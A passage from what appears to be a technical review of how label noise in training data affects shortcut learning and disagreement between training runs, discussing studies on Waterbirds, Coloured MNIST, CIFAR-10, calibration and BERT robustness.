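Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why real data might behave differently. Pre-trained networks learn a task quickly, so they have little time to memorise the wrong labels if training stops early. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, the network reproduced only about 28% of the wrong training labels. Real shortcuts are also not always simpler than the core feature. For example, a person's gender may be harder to recognise in a photograph than blond hair.

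The first reason applies to fine-tuned language models too. They have far more weights than training examples, so they could memorise every wrong label, but fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes over the data. How much this mechanism matters therefore depends on how long training continues.

### Noise that follows a feature

Feature-dependent noise can make a shortcut the better predictor of the recorded labels, whether or not the model memorises anything. Suppose annotators mislabel 60% of the favourable reviews that contain the word "slow", because they see the word and mark the review negative without reading on. A classifier minimises its cross-entropy loss on these reviews by giving them a 60% probability of being negative, so it will call them negative. More reviews from the same annotators would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

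With 100 such reviews, a classifier that goes by the verdict must memorise 60, while one that calls them all negative must memorise only 40. With 10,000, the numbers are 6,000 and 4,000. The shortcut's advantage therefore grows with the amount of data here, whereas under uniform noise more data helps the core feature.

If the verdict of a review is clear from its text, the best classifier's prediction flips once annotators mislabel more than half of the reviews like it. In the soundtrack example, they mislabelled exactly half of the unfavourable reviews that praised the soundtrack, so the best classifier would be undecided about those. If the text is ambiguous, less noise can flip the prediction. Suppose a review is 70% likely to be favourable given its wording, and annotators mislabel 30% of favourable reviews of that kind but no unfavourable ones. The chance of a positive label is then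 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the best classifier would predict a negative label.

Coloured MNIST is a widely used dataset built on this principle. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) takes MNIST's images of handwritten digits and sets the task of telling low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). It flips 25% of the labels at random and then colours each image red or green. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same recipe, the colours are chosen to match the label after flipping in 90% of cases in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half and only 10% in the test data.

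So the colour predicts the recorded label even where that label is wrong. This depends on adding the colour after the flips, as a comparison with a dataset coloured before them shows.

| In the training data | Colours based on recorded labels | Colours based on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the recorded label | 75% | 75% |
| Colour matches the recorded label | 85% | 67.5% |
| Where shape and colour conflict, the recorded label follows colour | 65% | 25% |

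In the standard version (the middle column), the best strategy on the training data is to always go by colour, which matches 85% of the training labels and 10% of the test labels. Ordinary training comes close to this strategy, with an average accuracy of 12.9% on Coloured MNIST in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). If the colours had been based on the true labels, the best strategy would have been to go by shape, even with the same 25% noise. The flips are random, but the finished dataset has feature-dependent noise. About 6% of labels are wrong where shape and colour agree, and 65% where they conflict.

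In another result from Qiao and Low, on Coloured MNIST, the accuracy of ordinary training on test data with mostly reversed colours fell from 97.1% without label noise to 77.8% at 10% noise and 39.5% at 25%. This fall is only weak evidence for the memorisation argument if they coloured the images according to the noisy labels, as the original recipe does, because colour would then have become the better predictor. They also found that the network reproduced 74.5% of the wrong training labels at the highest noise level, but with that colouring, a network that used only colour would reproduce about 85% of them without memorising any images. If the test labels were noisy too, a perfect shape classifier would score only 75% at 25% noise, which would explain part of the fall but not a score of 39.5%.

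### Where the errors lie

The same number of label errors can do more or less damage depending on where they fall. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for an ideal classifier, which always chooses the most probable recorded label. Under uniform noise, its accuracy on clean test data stays high until the noise rate reaches $(c-1)/c$, where $c$ is the number of classes. That threshold is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Under class-dependent noise, the threshold can be as low as 50% however many classes there are, because all the errors in one class may go to the same wrong label.

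Feature-dependent noise has no such safe range. If 10% of all labels are wrong and the errors are concentrated in one region of the data, most labels in that region may be wrong, in which case even an ideal classifier trained on them will get the region wrong. Oyen and colleagues argue that errors do the most harm far from the boundary between classes, among the clearest examples. Near the boundary, the classifier already makes mistakes, so there is less accuracy to lose.

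They tested this by training small networks on simulated data with up to ten classes. When they put the errors on the clearest examples, accuracy fell significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. The same networks tolerated those rates well when the noise was uniform.

The difference was smaller on real images. Oyen and colleagues compared class-dependent noise with feature-dependent noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They used visual similarity to estimate which images were typical of their class, and mislabelled those most often. With ordinary training and 20% noise, feature-dependent noise lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points more than class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, and by 3 to 4 points more on CIFAR-100. At 40% noise, the gap was 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-100 and ranged from about 3 points to slightly below zero on CIFAR-10.

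These experiments measured accuracy, not which features the networks used. A misplaced boundary is a shortcut only if the examples in the affected region share a feature irrelevant to the task, such as the word "slow". If the annotators' errors fall on lukewarm reviews, the model may learn to judge those reviews too harshly without learning a shortcut. The 2022 study's results on human-originated noise also leave open whether the networks learned shortcuts.

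### Coincidences among rare words

Uniform noise can also produce misleading cues by chance. Take a word that occurs in only five training reviews, all of them favourable. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that at least three of the five carry a negative label is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

That is about 0.9%, but a large dataset contains many rare words. If 10,000 words have this pattern, about 86 of them will appear mostly with the wrong label. The number rises steeply with the noise rate, from about 12 at 5% noise to about 580 at 20%. The chance is much lower for more common words. At 10% noise, a word that occurs in 20 favourable reviews has less than a one in a million chance of appearing mostly with the wrong label.

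Accidental associations between words and labels also exist in clean data. If a word unrelated to the verdict occurs in five reviews, there is a 6% chance that all five belong to the same class. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 would appear in only one class, even with no labelling errors. Uniform noise does not increase that number when the classes are balanced, because flipping a random label gives another random label.

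Label noise changes how useful these associations are to the model. In clean data, a model that recognises the verdict predicts every label correctly, so the accidental words can't improve its predictions. When some labels are wrong, the verdict no longer predicts all of them, and the model can reduce the remaining loss by using a word that happens to appear with several of the wrong labels. Such a word is now a spurious correlation by Tanaka and colleagues' definition.

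It is less clear whether a model would pick up a cue from so few examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) investigates how many training examples with an unusual pattern are needed for a noticeable effect. It mentions a training set with a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, where a face classifier could use the background as a cue for his name. A rare cue may have less effect in text, because a pre-trained language model represents similar words in similar ways. Three mislabelled reviews containing "harpsichord" would therefore have to compete with many correctly labelled reviews containing "piano".

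Even if a model learned all 86 cues, each would affect only the few new reviews containing its word, so average accuracy would hardly change, as link 4 requires. The errors would also be too scattered to show up as a weakness on any recognisable kind of review. Every run on the same data is exposed to the same coincidences, but that doesn't establish that the runs would make the same errors.

### When label noise reduced reliance on shortcuts

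In one set of experiments, label noise made networks rely less on shortcuts. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) added random label errors for this purpose. With 20% noise on the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.9%, while average accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.8%. On Waterbirds, 10% noise raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 58.2%.

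Worst-group accuracy can improve without any change in the features a network has learned. Seo and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that classifies hair colour, and its worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points. They therefore also estimated how much information the network's internal features carried about the person's gender, beyond what hair colour would reveal. Label noise reduced this measure from 0.435 to 0.286. At 40% noise it fell further, to 0.209, although worst-group accuracy dropped back to 60.6%.

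Seo and colleagues suggest that noise disrupts spurious correlations more than it disrupts the real relationship between image and label. The memorisation argument of Qiao and Low implies the reverse. A difference in method may explain the conflict. Seo and colleagues redrew the errors for every mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one training step. An image labelled "blond" would have the wrong label in about 10 of the 50 passes over the data and the right one in the other 40. An annotator's mistake, by contrast, is the same in every pass.

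Redrawn noise leaves no wrong label to memorise. Averaged over many passes, the loss on an image to which the network gives probability $p$ of its correct label is

$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.8$. A classifier that uses the core feature can reach that value on every image without memorising anything, while a shortcut classifier still has to memorise the exceptions. In the film example, the core feature would keep its full advantage of 100 at 20% noise instead of dropping to 60. The other two mechanisms also fail, because no feature predicts the errors and any coincidence disappears in the next pass.

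The difference in method can explain why redrawn noise did no harm, but not why it helped. It may have helped by acting as regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. With a target of 80%, the network gains less from memorising exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation improved worst-group error in overparameterised models but made average error worse, which is the same pattern that Seo and colleagues saw on CelebA.

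Other differences between the studies could matter too. Seo and colleagues used a smaller network than Qiao and Low and balanced the classes during training. The noise also didn't always help. When they added it to Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.0% on CelebA hair colour but fell from 72.4% to 70.6% on Waterbirds. One could test the role of fixed errors by training the same network on the same images at the same noise rate, once with fixed errors and once with redrawn ones. If the explanation based on fixed errors is right, only they should increase reliance on shortcuts.

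The fixed errors are the relevant case for real datasets. Seo and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat all label noise as harmful, but they do not show that annotators' mistakes protect a model from shortcuts.

### Errors concentrated on the exceptions

Jo and colleagues tested an especially harmful kind of fixed noise, in which all the errors fall on the rare groups. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, the background conflicts with the bird in only 240 of 4,795 images. If 60% of those 240 labels are wrong, the dataset has 144 errors, or 3% of its labels, and each wrong label agrees with the background. A classifier that uses only the background therefore has to memorise 96 images, while one that recognises the birds has to memorise 144.

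Uniform noise would need far more errors to do comparable damage. At a rate of 30%, it would produce about 1,440 wrong labels, but the bird classifier would still have 96 fewer images to memorise than the background classifier. When the 144 errors all fall on the exceptions, the background classifier has 48 fewer images to memorise than the bird classifier.

Jo and colleagues compared methods for training on data with both shortcuts and noisy labels. Many existing methods treat high-loss examples as exceptions to a shortcut and give them more weight. When labels are noisy, this also gives more weight to mislabelled examples. On Waterbirds, 30% uniform noise reduced the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO from 90.6% to 52.2%.

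Their own method, POTER, avoids using the loss. It relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

1. The researchers build a reference set from a small amount of correctly labelled data, using mainly the rare groups.
2. A pre-trained network turns every image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two images measures how different they look.
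3. For each class, an algorithm finds the cheapest way to turn the training set into the reference set. This gives every training image a score $f$, which is high if giving the image more weight would make the match more expensive.
4. Each image gets a training weight proportional to $e^{-f/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ.

When a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, it gets a low weight because it looks unlike the waterbirds on land in the reference set. An ordinary waterbird on open water also gets a low weight. With 30% uniform noise, POTER kept a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA.

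The closest competitor was KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) had reported that this kind of approach worked well over a broad range of uniform noise. In the tests by Jo and colleagues, KNN-RAD scored 68.9% on Waterbirds at 30% uniform noise. When they mislabelled only the rare groups, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% at a 10% noise rate to 7.5% at 60%, where POTER still scored 78.3%. Comparing an image with its neighbours spreads errors if most of its neighbours have wrong labels.

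These tests compare repair methods with each other, so they don't measure how much the noise increases reliance on shortcuts in ordinary training. POTER also needs a clean reference set with group labels, which a practitioner who doesn't know which shortcuts to look for won't have. Still, the pattern of errors is plausible, because a hurried annotator who goes by the soundtrack instead of the verdict will mislabel only the reviews where the two conflict.

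## When learned errors make models disagree, and when they make them agree

Every run trains on the same wrong labels, so the runs may all learn the same mistakes and agree with each other. Link 3 of the claim is that different runs pick up different shortcuts and disagree more. It therefore needs evidence that the learned errors differ between runs, as well as evidence that models learn from label errors.

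### Disagreement at a fixed accuracy

In a task with two categories, let $p(x)$ be the share of runs that misjudge item $x$. Two runs disagree on the item when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2p(x)(1-p(x))$ for a random pair. The average of $p(x)$ over all items is the runs' mean error rate, $e$. Because $\mathbb{E}[p^2] = e^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$,

$$\text{disagreement} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = 2\left[e(1-e) - \mathrm{Var}(p)\right]$$

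*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves an equivalent formula for sets of equally good models. The table applies it to three groups of runs, all with an error rate of 10%.

| Where the runs err | Var(p) | Disagreement | Error of a vote of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item is wrong in 10% of runs | 0 | 18% | 0% |
| A fifth of the items are wrong in 50% of runs | 0.04 | 10% | 10% |
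| A tenth of the items are wrong in every run | 0.09 | 0% | 10% |

Runs with equal accuracy disagree less when their errors are concentrated on fewer items. The middle row also shows that runs can disagree a fair amount even when a vote among them is no better than a single run.

The formula limits how label noise could raise disagreement without reducing accuracy. Two runs are both wrong on a share $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ of the items, and disagreement equals $2e - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p^2]$. If $e$ stays fixed, disagreement rises only if the runs share fewer mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, of which every run misjudges 60 and half the runs misjudge each of another 80. The error rate is 10% and disagreement is 4%. For disagreement to reach 6% at the same accuracy, the 60 would have to fall to 40 and the 80 rise to 120. Some runs would have to correctly judge 20 reviews that every run used to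 misjudge, and it is hard to see why wrong labels would help with that. Alternatively, errors could spread from a few items to many.

Link 4 is less strict because it requires only that accuracy barely change. If noise adds errors and removes none, disagreement can rise by at most twice the loss in accuracy. The rise comes close to that limit when each new error affects only a few runs. In the BoolQ experiment by Zhou and colleagues, pairs of RoBERTa runs disagreed on 5.2% of questions. Losing one percentage point of accuracy could raise that to about 7.2%, an increase of more than a third. Links 3 and 4 can therefore both hold if few runs share each new error.

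With more than two categories, two runs can both be wrong and still disagree. If $q_k(x)$ is the share of runs that choose category $k$ for input $x$, disagreement is $1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k q_k^2\right]$. For example, if every run tags a word wrongly in a task with ten possible tags, the runs agree completely when they all call it a verb, but two runs disagree 89% of the time when each picks one of the nine wrong tags at random. Annotators' mistakes usually favour a particular wrong answer, as when crowd workers confused "advice" with "advise", so runs that learn such a mistake will tend to agree.

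### What each route to a shortcut predicts

Label noise that follows a feature of the text mostly produces shared errors. Once annotators mislabel more than about half of the reviews with that feature, the wrong label becomes the best prediction of the training label. When the mislabelled share is well above or below half, runs that don't memorise the wrong labels will all make the same prediction. The seed matters only when the share is close to half, because the two labels are then nearly tied.

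A simple invented example shows how narrow that range can be. In a test set of 1,000 reviews, 100 describe bad films with good soundtracks. Each run estimates the share of such reviews that are labeled positive in the training data. The estimates are normally distributed around the true share, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A run classifies such reviews as positive if its estimate is above 50%.

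| Share mislabelled in training | Runs that misjudge such a review | Error added over all 1,000 | Disagreement added over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 45% | 16% | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 55% | 84% | 8.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 60% | 98% | 9.8 points | 0.4 points |

As the noise increases, disagreement rises and then falls, while the error rate keeps rising. An experimenter who compared only 50% and 60% noise would conclude that label noise makes models agree.

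Near-ties also raise a measurement problem. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) studies predictive multiplicity, in which models with statistically indistinguishable performance give conflicting predictions for the same item. It describes two measures from earlier work. Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least one competing model contradicts a chosen baseline model, and discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a user replaced the baseline with a competing model. In the earlier table of ten reviews, with run A as the baseline, ambiguity is 30% and discrepancy is 20%.

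Both measures count predicted labels, as disagreement does. Hsu and Calmon point out that two models count as contradicting each other if one gives two categories scores of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, although the models are practically identical. Their measure uses the scores. With two categories, it ranges from 1, when the models give identical scores, to 2, when they are certain of opposite answers. It is about 1.0002 for the models in this example and about 1.64 for two models that give opposite answers with 95% confidence. If label noise mainly pushes scores towards 50%, runs will disagree more often even if they all rely on the same features.

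The difficulty of memorising exceptions gives little reason to expect models to disagree. In the linear setting that Qiao and Low analysed, only one classifier fits the training data with the smallest norm, so all runs that reach it are identical. Jordan (2023) reports a similar result in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, where the accuracy of a regularised linear model trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10 varied with a standard deviation of less than 0.01 points. Neural networks have many solutions, so the seed could decide between the core feature and the shortcut when the training data is about equally hard to fit with either, as it was at 25% noise in the film-genre example. Far from that noise level, the difference in difficulty favours the same feature in every run.

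Coincidences among rare words are the most promising source of disagreement. A mislabelled review contains several unusual words, and different training runs could use different ones to fit the wrong label. This resembles the earlier case of ten interchangeable shortcuts, in which disagreement was close to the limit of twice the error rate. But a cue learned from a handful of training reviews may change the predicted label only for reviews whose predicted probability was already close to 50%.

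### Training noise that reappears in the predictions

Networks trained until they fit every label behave differently from the runs in the invented model. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, then relabelled a random 30% of the cats as objects. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a large image network until it fit every training label. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and classified the other animals almost normally, although no training label identified which animals were cats.

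A classifier that always chose the more probable label would have called every cat an animal, because 70% of the training cats had the correct label. In a related experiment with all ten classes, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled between 0 and 100% of the images in one class as another class. The share of new images from the first class that the network assigned to the second rose roughly in line with the noise rate. An ideal classifier would have switched abruptly from one label to the other. They saw similar behaviour in decision trees.

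These errors are structured because they fall on cats, but they create disagreement only when different runs misjudge different cats. If every run misjudged the same 30% of cats, the noise would add 3 points of error and no disagreement. If each run instead had an independent 30% chance of misjudging any given cat, the noise would still add 3 points of error, but also 4.2 points of disagreement.

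Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that the errors are of this random kind, at least when each network trains on a fresh sample of noisy data, and report preliminary experiments that support this. They also observe that ensembles come much closer to the ideal classifier than single networks, especially with label noise. This would follow from the conjecture, since a vote of many networks calls a cat an animal if 70% of them do. In some experiments, combining networks with different starting weights worked about as well as combining networks with different training data.

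This is close to what Chong and colleagues proposed, that structured label noise leads to structured errors which vary between runs and largely disappear in an ensemble. But the networks may have spread each wrong label to similar images without learning a general rule about cats. Nakkiran and Bansal prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, behaves in the same way under mild assumptions.

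The result also depends on long training. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped early, the network had not fitted the wrong labels and did not reproduce them on new images. A simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs did not show the effect either. The effect should therefore be weaker in fine-tuned language models, unless they train long enough to fit many of the wrong labels. A practitioner with some verified labels could check whether a model has fitted them by counting how many of the known errors it reproduces on its training set.

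### When disagreement equals the error rate

Chong and colleagues cited the 2022 conference version of *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, but its results pose a difficulty for their hypothesis. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks with the same settings and measured how often the two networks in a pair gave different labels. This disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but it was close to the error rate. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images.

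| Difference between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

In a two-category task, disagreement equals the error rate when $\mathbb{E}[p^2] = e/2$, which means that another run repeats half of any run's mistakes. A mixture of easy items that every run gets right and hard items that each run guesses at random would produce this, as in the middle row of the first table above. Nakkiran and Bansal rejected that explanation for a similar pattern because disagreement was well above or below the error rate on many individual items, and the differences cancelled out only on average.

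Jiang and colleagues explain the cancellation by calibration. A group of runs is calibrated if the share of runs that vote for a category matches how often that category is correct. Among reviews that 70% of runs call positive, two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the runs are calibrated, 70% of these reviews are positive, and the 30% of runs that vote negative are wrong about them. The other 30% of the reviews are negative, and 70% of runs are wrong about those. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. The same holds whatever share of runs votes positive, so disagreement equals error over the whole test set.

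If the equality held exactly before and after label noise, links 3 and 4 would contradict each other. Disagreement could then rise only by as much as accuracy fell.

The equality between disagreement and error depends on which labels the runs are calibrated to. If runs reproduce 10% uniform noise at random, so that each run misjudges each item with a probability of 10%, they disagree on 18% of items. Their error is also 18% when the test labels have the same kind of noise, because a run can be right where the label is wrong. Against correct labels, their error is only 10%. Disagreement can therefore exceed the true error rate when runs imitate the noise, although the noise in this example still lowers accuracy by ten points.

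Fine-tuned language models may not satisfy the equality in the first place. Pairs of RoBERTa runs on BoolQ shared more than four in five of their mistakes, whereas the equality would require half. Pre-trained image networks came close to the equality in most of Jiang and colleagues' tests, even on pictures in a different style from the training data, although the team had expected them to disagree rarely because pre-training would predispose them to particular features. Results from image networks are therefore weak evidence of how strongly a shared pre-trained model makes text classifiers agree.

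Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that using the explanation to estimate error without labels is circular. Calibration has to hold on the data of interest, and checking that requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper, though they suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption for data like the training set.

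Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included test images on which the networks disagreed more, even among ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It was worse still on a dataset that mixes in images from another source. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off instead of growing with the calibration error, so calibration doesn't fully explain why error and disagreement stay so close. Jiang and colleagues also note that their theory covers the average over many runs. It doesn't explain why error and disagreement are nearly equal for a single pair of networks.

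Kirsch and Gal also show that the same equality holds for a single calibrated model if we draw two predictions at random from its probabilities. This bears on link 3 because the two predictions can differ without any difference in what the model has learned. Disagreement therefore measures total uncertainty, including uncertainty about inherently ambiguous items, so an increase after adding label noise would not show that the runs had learned different features.

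### Variation between runs without shortcuts

Jordan takes the calibration argument further and applies it to the variation in accuracy between runs. For $n$ test items on which errors occur independently, the variance of accuracy across runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\text{disagreement}}{2n}$$

If disagreement equals the error rate, the variance is $e/2n$. For 1,000 reviews and an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. Jordan proves that the formula holds on average for calibrated runs in two-category tasks, as long as the runs hardly differ in accuracy on unlimited new data. He tested it on 511 tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it predicted the variation between runs almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

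This argument does not require label noise or shortcuts, because some variation between seeds is unavoidable on a finite test set. The formula covers only accuracy, so it does not explain why Chong and colleagues saw more variation in detection scores than in task accuracy.

Jordan's data can also be used to look for run-dependent shortcuts, which can make accuracy vary more than it would if errors were independent. He trained 60,000 networks for 64 passes over CIFAR-10. The formula for independent errors predicted a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.149. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

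A close match in overall variance could still hide shortcuts. If each run learns one of ten equally likely shortcuts, and each shortcut causes 20 errors, every run has the same accuracy. Comparing pairs of items would reveal the shortcuts, because two reviews misclassified through the same shortcut would both be wrong in 10% of runs, while independence would predict 1%. Jordan compared pairs of test images and found only five, out of about 50 million, that departed from independence by more than two percentage points. Run-dependent shortcuts of this size therefore seem unlikely on CIFAR-10, but he did not add label noise, which might have created some.

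Results on text were mixed. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases. For the smaller model, he estimated that accuracy on unlimited new data would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. If half of the runs relied on a shortcut that caused errors on a fixed group of texts, that group could make up no more than about 0.4% of the data. For the larger model, the estimate was 2.08 points, but its accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs, which Jordan attributes to unstable training. Runs that fail to learn the task would produce such differences even without shortcuts.

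The variation was also larger on test images unlike the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches. Shortcuts that differ between runs could cause this, since they reduce accuracy most where the training correlations no longer hold, but Jordan writes that the cause is unknown.

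One of his side experiments produced a pattern much like the one Chong and colleagues wanted to explain. He weakened CIFAR-10 training either by removing 80% of the images or by turning off data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts images during training. Both changes gave an average accuracy of 87.5%. Without augmentation, the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large as with fewer images, and a large ensemble reached 91.2% instead of 89.8%. A change in the training procedure can therefore increase both the variation between runs and the gain from averaging, at equal accuracy and with the same labels.

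### Noise and the number of equally good models

Another argument for link 3 is that noise may leave more models tied for best. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin $\theta$ of the lowest possible. Semenova and colleagues argue that noisier data make these sets larger and more diverse.

Their proofs cover less than that. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, they prove that noise increases the share of models that are nearly optimal, but the noise is in the inputs, not the labels. For decision trees, they prove under certain assumptions that good models make up a larger share of shallow trees than of deeper ones. They then argue that analysts with noisy data will choose shallower trees. For uniform label noise, they prove only that an upper limit on disagreement rises. If the best model has a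 training error of $\hat{L}$, the limit is

$$\text{disagreement} \le 2(\hat{L}+\theta)(1-\hat{L}-\theta) + 2\theta$$

With a training error of 5% and a margin of 1%, the models can disagree on at most 13.3% of the training items. Flipping 10% of the labels at random raises the same classifier's error to about 14% and the limit on disagreement to 27.5%. The error rises only because more of the labels are wrong, and the classifier's predictions stay the same, so the higher limit doesn't imply that the models disagree more.

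Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, most of them tables of facts about people or products, and listed all the nearly optimal sparse decision trees. On average, the number of such trees grew with the noise. Disagreement between them also tended to grow, except on two datasets that were probably very noisy to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that experiments, more than theory, support the connection between noise and diversity.

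It is doubtful whether this transfers to fine-tuned language models. A network that fits every training label has zero training error with or without noise, so the upper limit stays just under $4\theta$. If fine-tuning stops before the model fits the wrong labels, its training error rises with the noise, and so does the limit. But separate runs start from the same pre-trained weights, so they may reach only a small part of the set of good models.

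Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, show that a larger set of models with near-best accuracy need not disagree more. They trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness on image and tabular data. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer networks close to the best accuracy than changing the data order or dropout did, but those networks contradicted one another on more items. The study did not vary label noise, but its results suggest that counting good models is not a substitute for measuring their disagreement.

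If label noise causes disagreement, correcting labels should reduce it. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) tried a similar approach on groups of models from several learning algorithms. They flipped training labels that strongly contradicted the models' average prediction, then optionally retrained on the changed labels. This could improve accuracy, but on its own it did not consistently reduce disagreement.

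That is only weak evidence against link 3, because nobody had verified that the flipped labels were wrong, and the procedure finds only labels that the models had not learned. It would miss any annotator error that the models had learned, because their average prediction would match the wrong label. Haghighat and colleagues note the same limitation in another of their methods, which corrects models where they contradict each other. That method cannot find a bias that the models share, because a shared bias does not make them disagree.

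### One set of wrong labels for every run

Runs on the same dataset share the same individual label errors as well as the same type of noise. A model trained on these labels may do well on average, but nobody can tell which of its predictions are wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "lottery of mistakes" for the people affected by the model's decisions.

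In their example, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses 10% of the cases. Only 1% of the labels are wrong, but each wrong label belongs to a patient who tested negative. All of the 91% of patients who test negative are therefore exposed to the lottery, although each has only about a 1.1% chance of having the disease.

Their measure of harm, regret, counts cases where a prediction matches the recorded label but is wrong, or the reverse. They prove that under ordinary training, a person's expected regret equals the probability that their label is wrong, however good or bad the classifier is. Regret therefore measures how far we can trust an assessment of individual predictions, not whether label noise has led the model to make more mistakes.

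A second measure does involve the models. It requires an estimate of how often each kind of label is wrong:

1. Draw a plausible set of label errors from the estimated error rates, and discard draws that would be very unlikely.
2. Flip those labels to create a possible clean version of the dataset.
3. Train a model on that version.
4. Repeat the process many times, and record how often the model's prediction for each person differs from that person's label in the possible clean version.

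Nagaraj and colleagues call the result "ambiguity", a different quantity from the one Hsu and Calmon describe. They prove that ambiguity is higher for people whose labels are more likely to be wrong, provided that the models are right more often than not.

In this procedure the models differ because their training labels differ, whereas changing the random seed leaves the labels unchanged. Suppose three mislabelled reviews happen to make "harpsichord" look like a sign of a bad film. Another round of annotation might have produced a different coincidence, but retraining on the existing labels with new seeds cannot show that.

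## Experiments that compare random with realistic label errors

If wrong labels lead models to rely on shortcuts, errors that follow a pattern in the text should do more damage than the same number of random flips. Several teams have compared the two on text since 2022, mostly by measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test data. These measurements test the claim that average accuracy barely changes (link 4). They are less useful for testing whether models learned shortcuts (link 1) or made structured errors (link 2), because an accuracy score does not show which examples a model got wrong, or why.

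### Labels from keyword rules

Weak supervision is a cheap way to label a large dataset. A programmer writes simple rules, and a computer applies them to every text. One rule might label a headline "Africa" if it names an African country or capital. The resulting errors are feature-dependent because the rules label each text by its features, such as the words it contains.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared realistic label errors with artificial ones. They flipped labels in IMDB and in AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics, and fine-tuned BERT on the altered data. They also fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on small sets of Hausa and Yorùbá news headlines. These headlines had labels from both people and rules, so the researchers knew how many of the rules' labels were wrong. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data.

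| Data | Source of wrong labels | Share wrong | Accuracy, training stopped early | Accuracy, training continued to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | none | 0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| AG-News | random flips | 40% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| AG-News | random flips | 70% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| AG-News | flips to one fixed wrong topic | 40% | 92.3% | 76.1% |
| IMDB | random flips | 40% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Yorùbá | none | 0% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
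| Yorùbá | rules | 33% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa | none | 0% | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| Hausa | rules | 50% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

When random flips left only 30% of the AG-News training labels correct, the model trained with early stopping still scored 85.5%. On Hausa, where rules produced the training labels and about half were correct, the model scored 47.0%, no better than the rules themselves.

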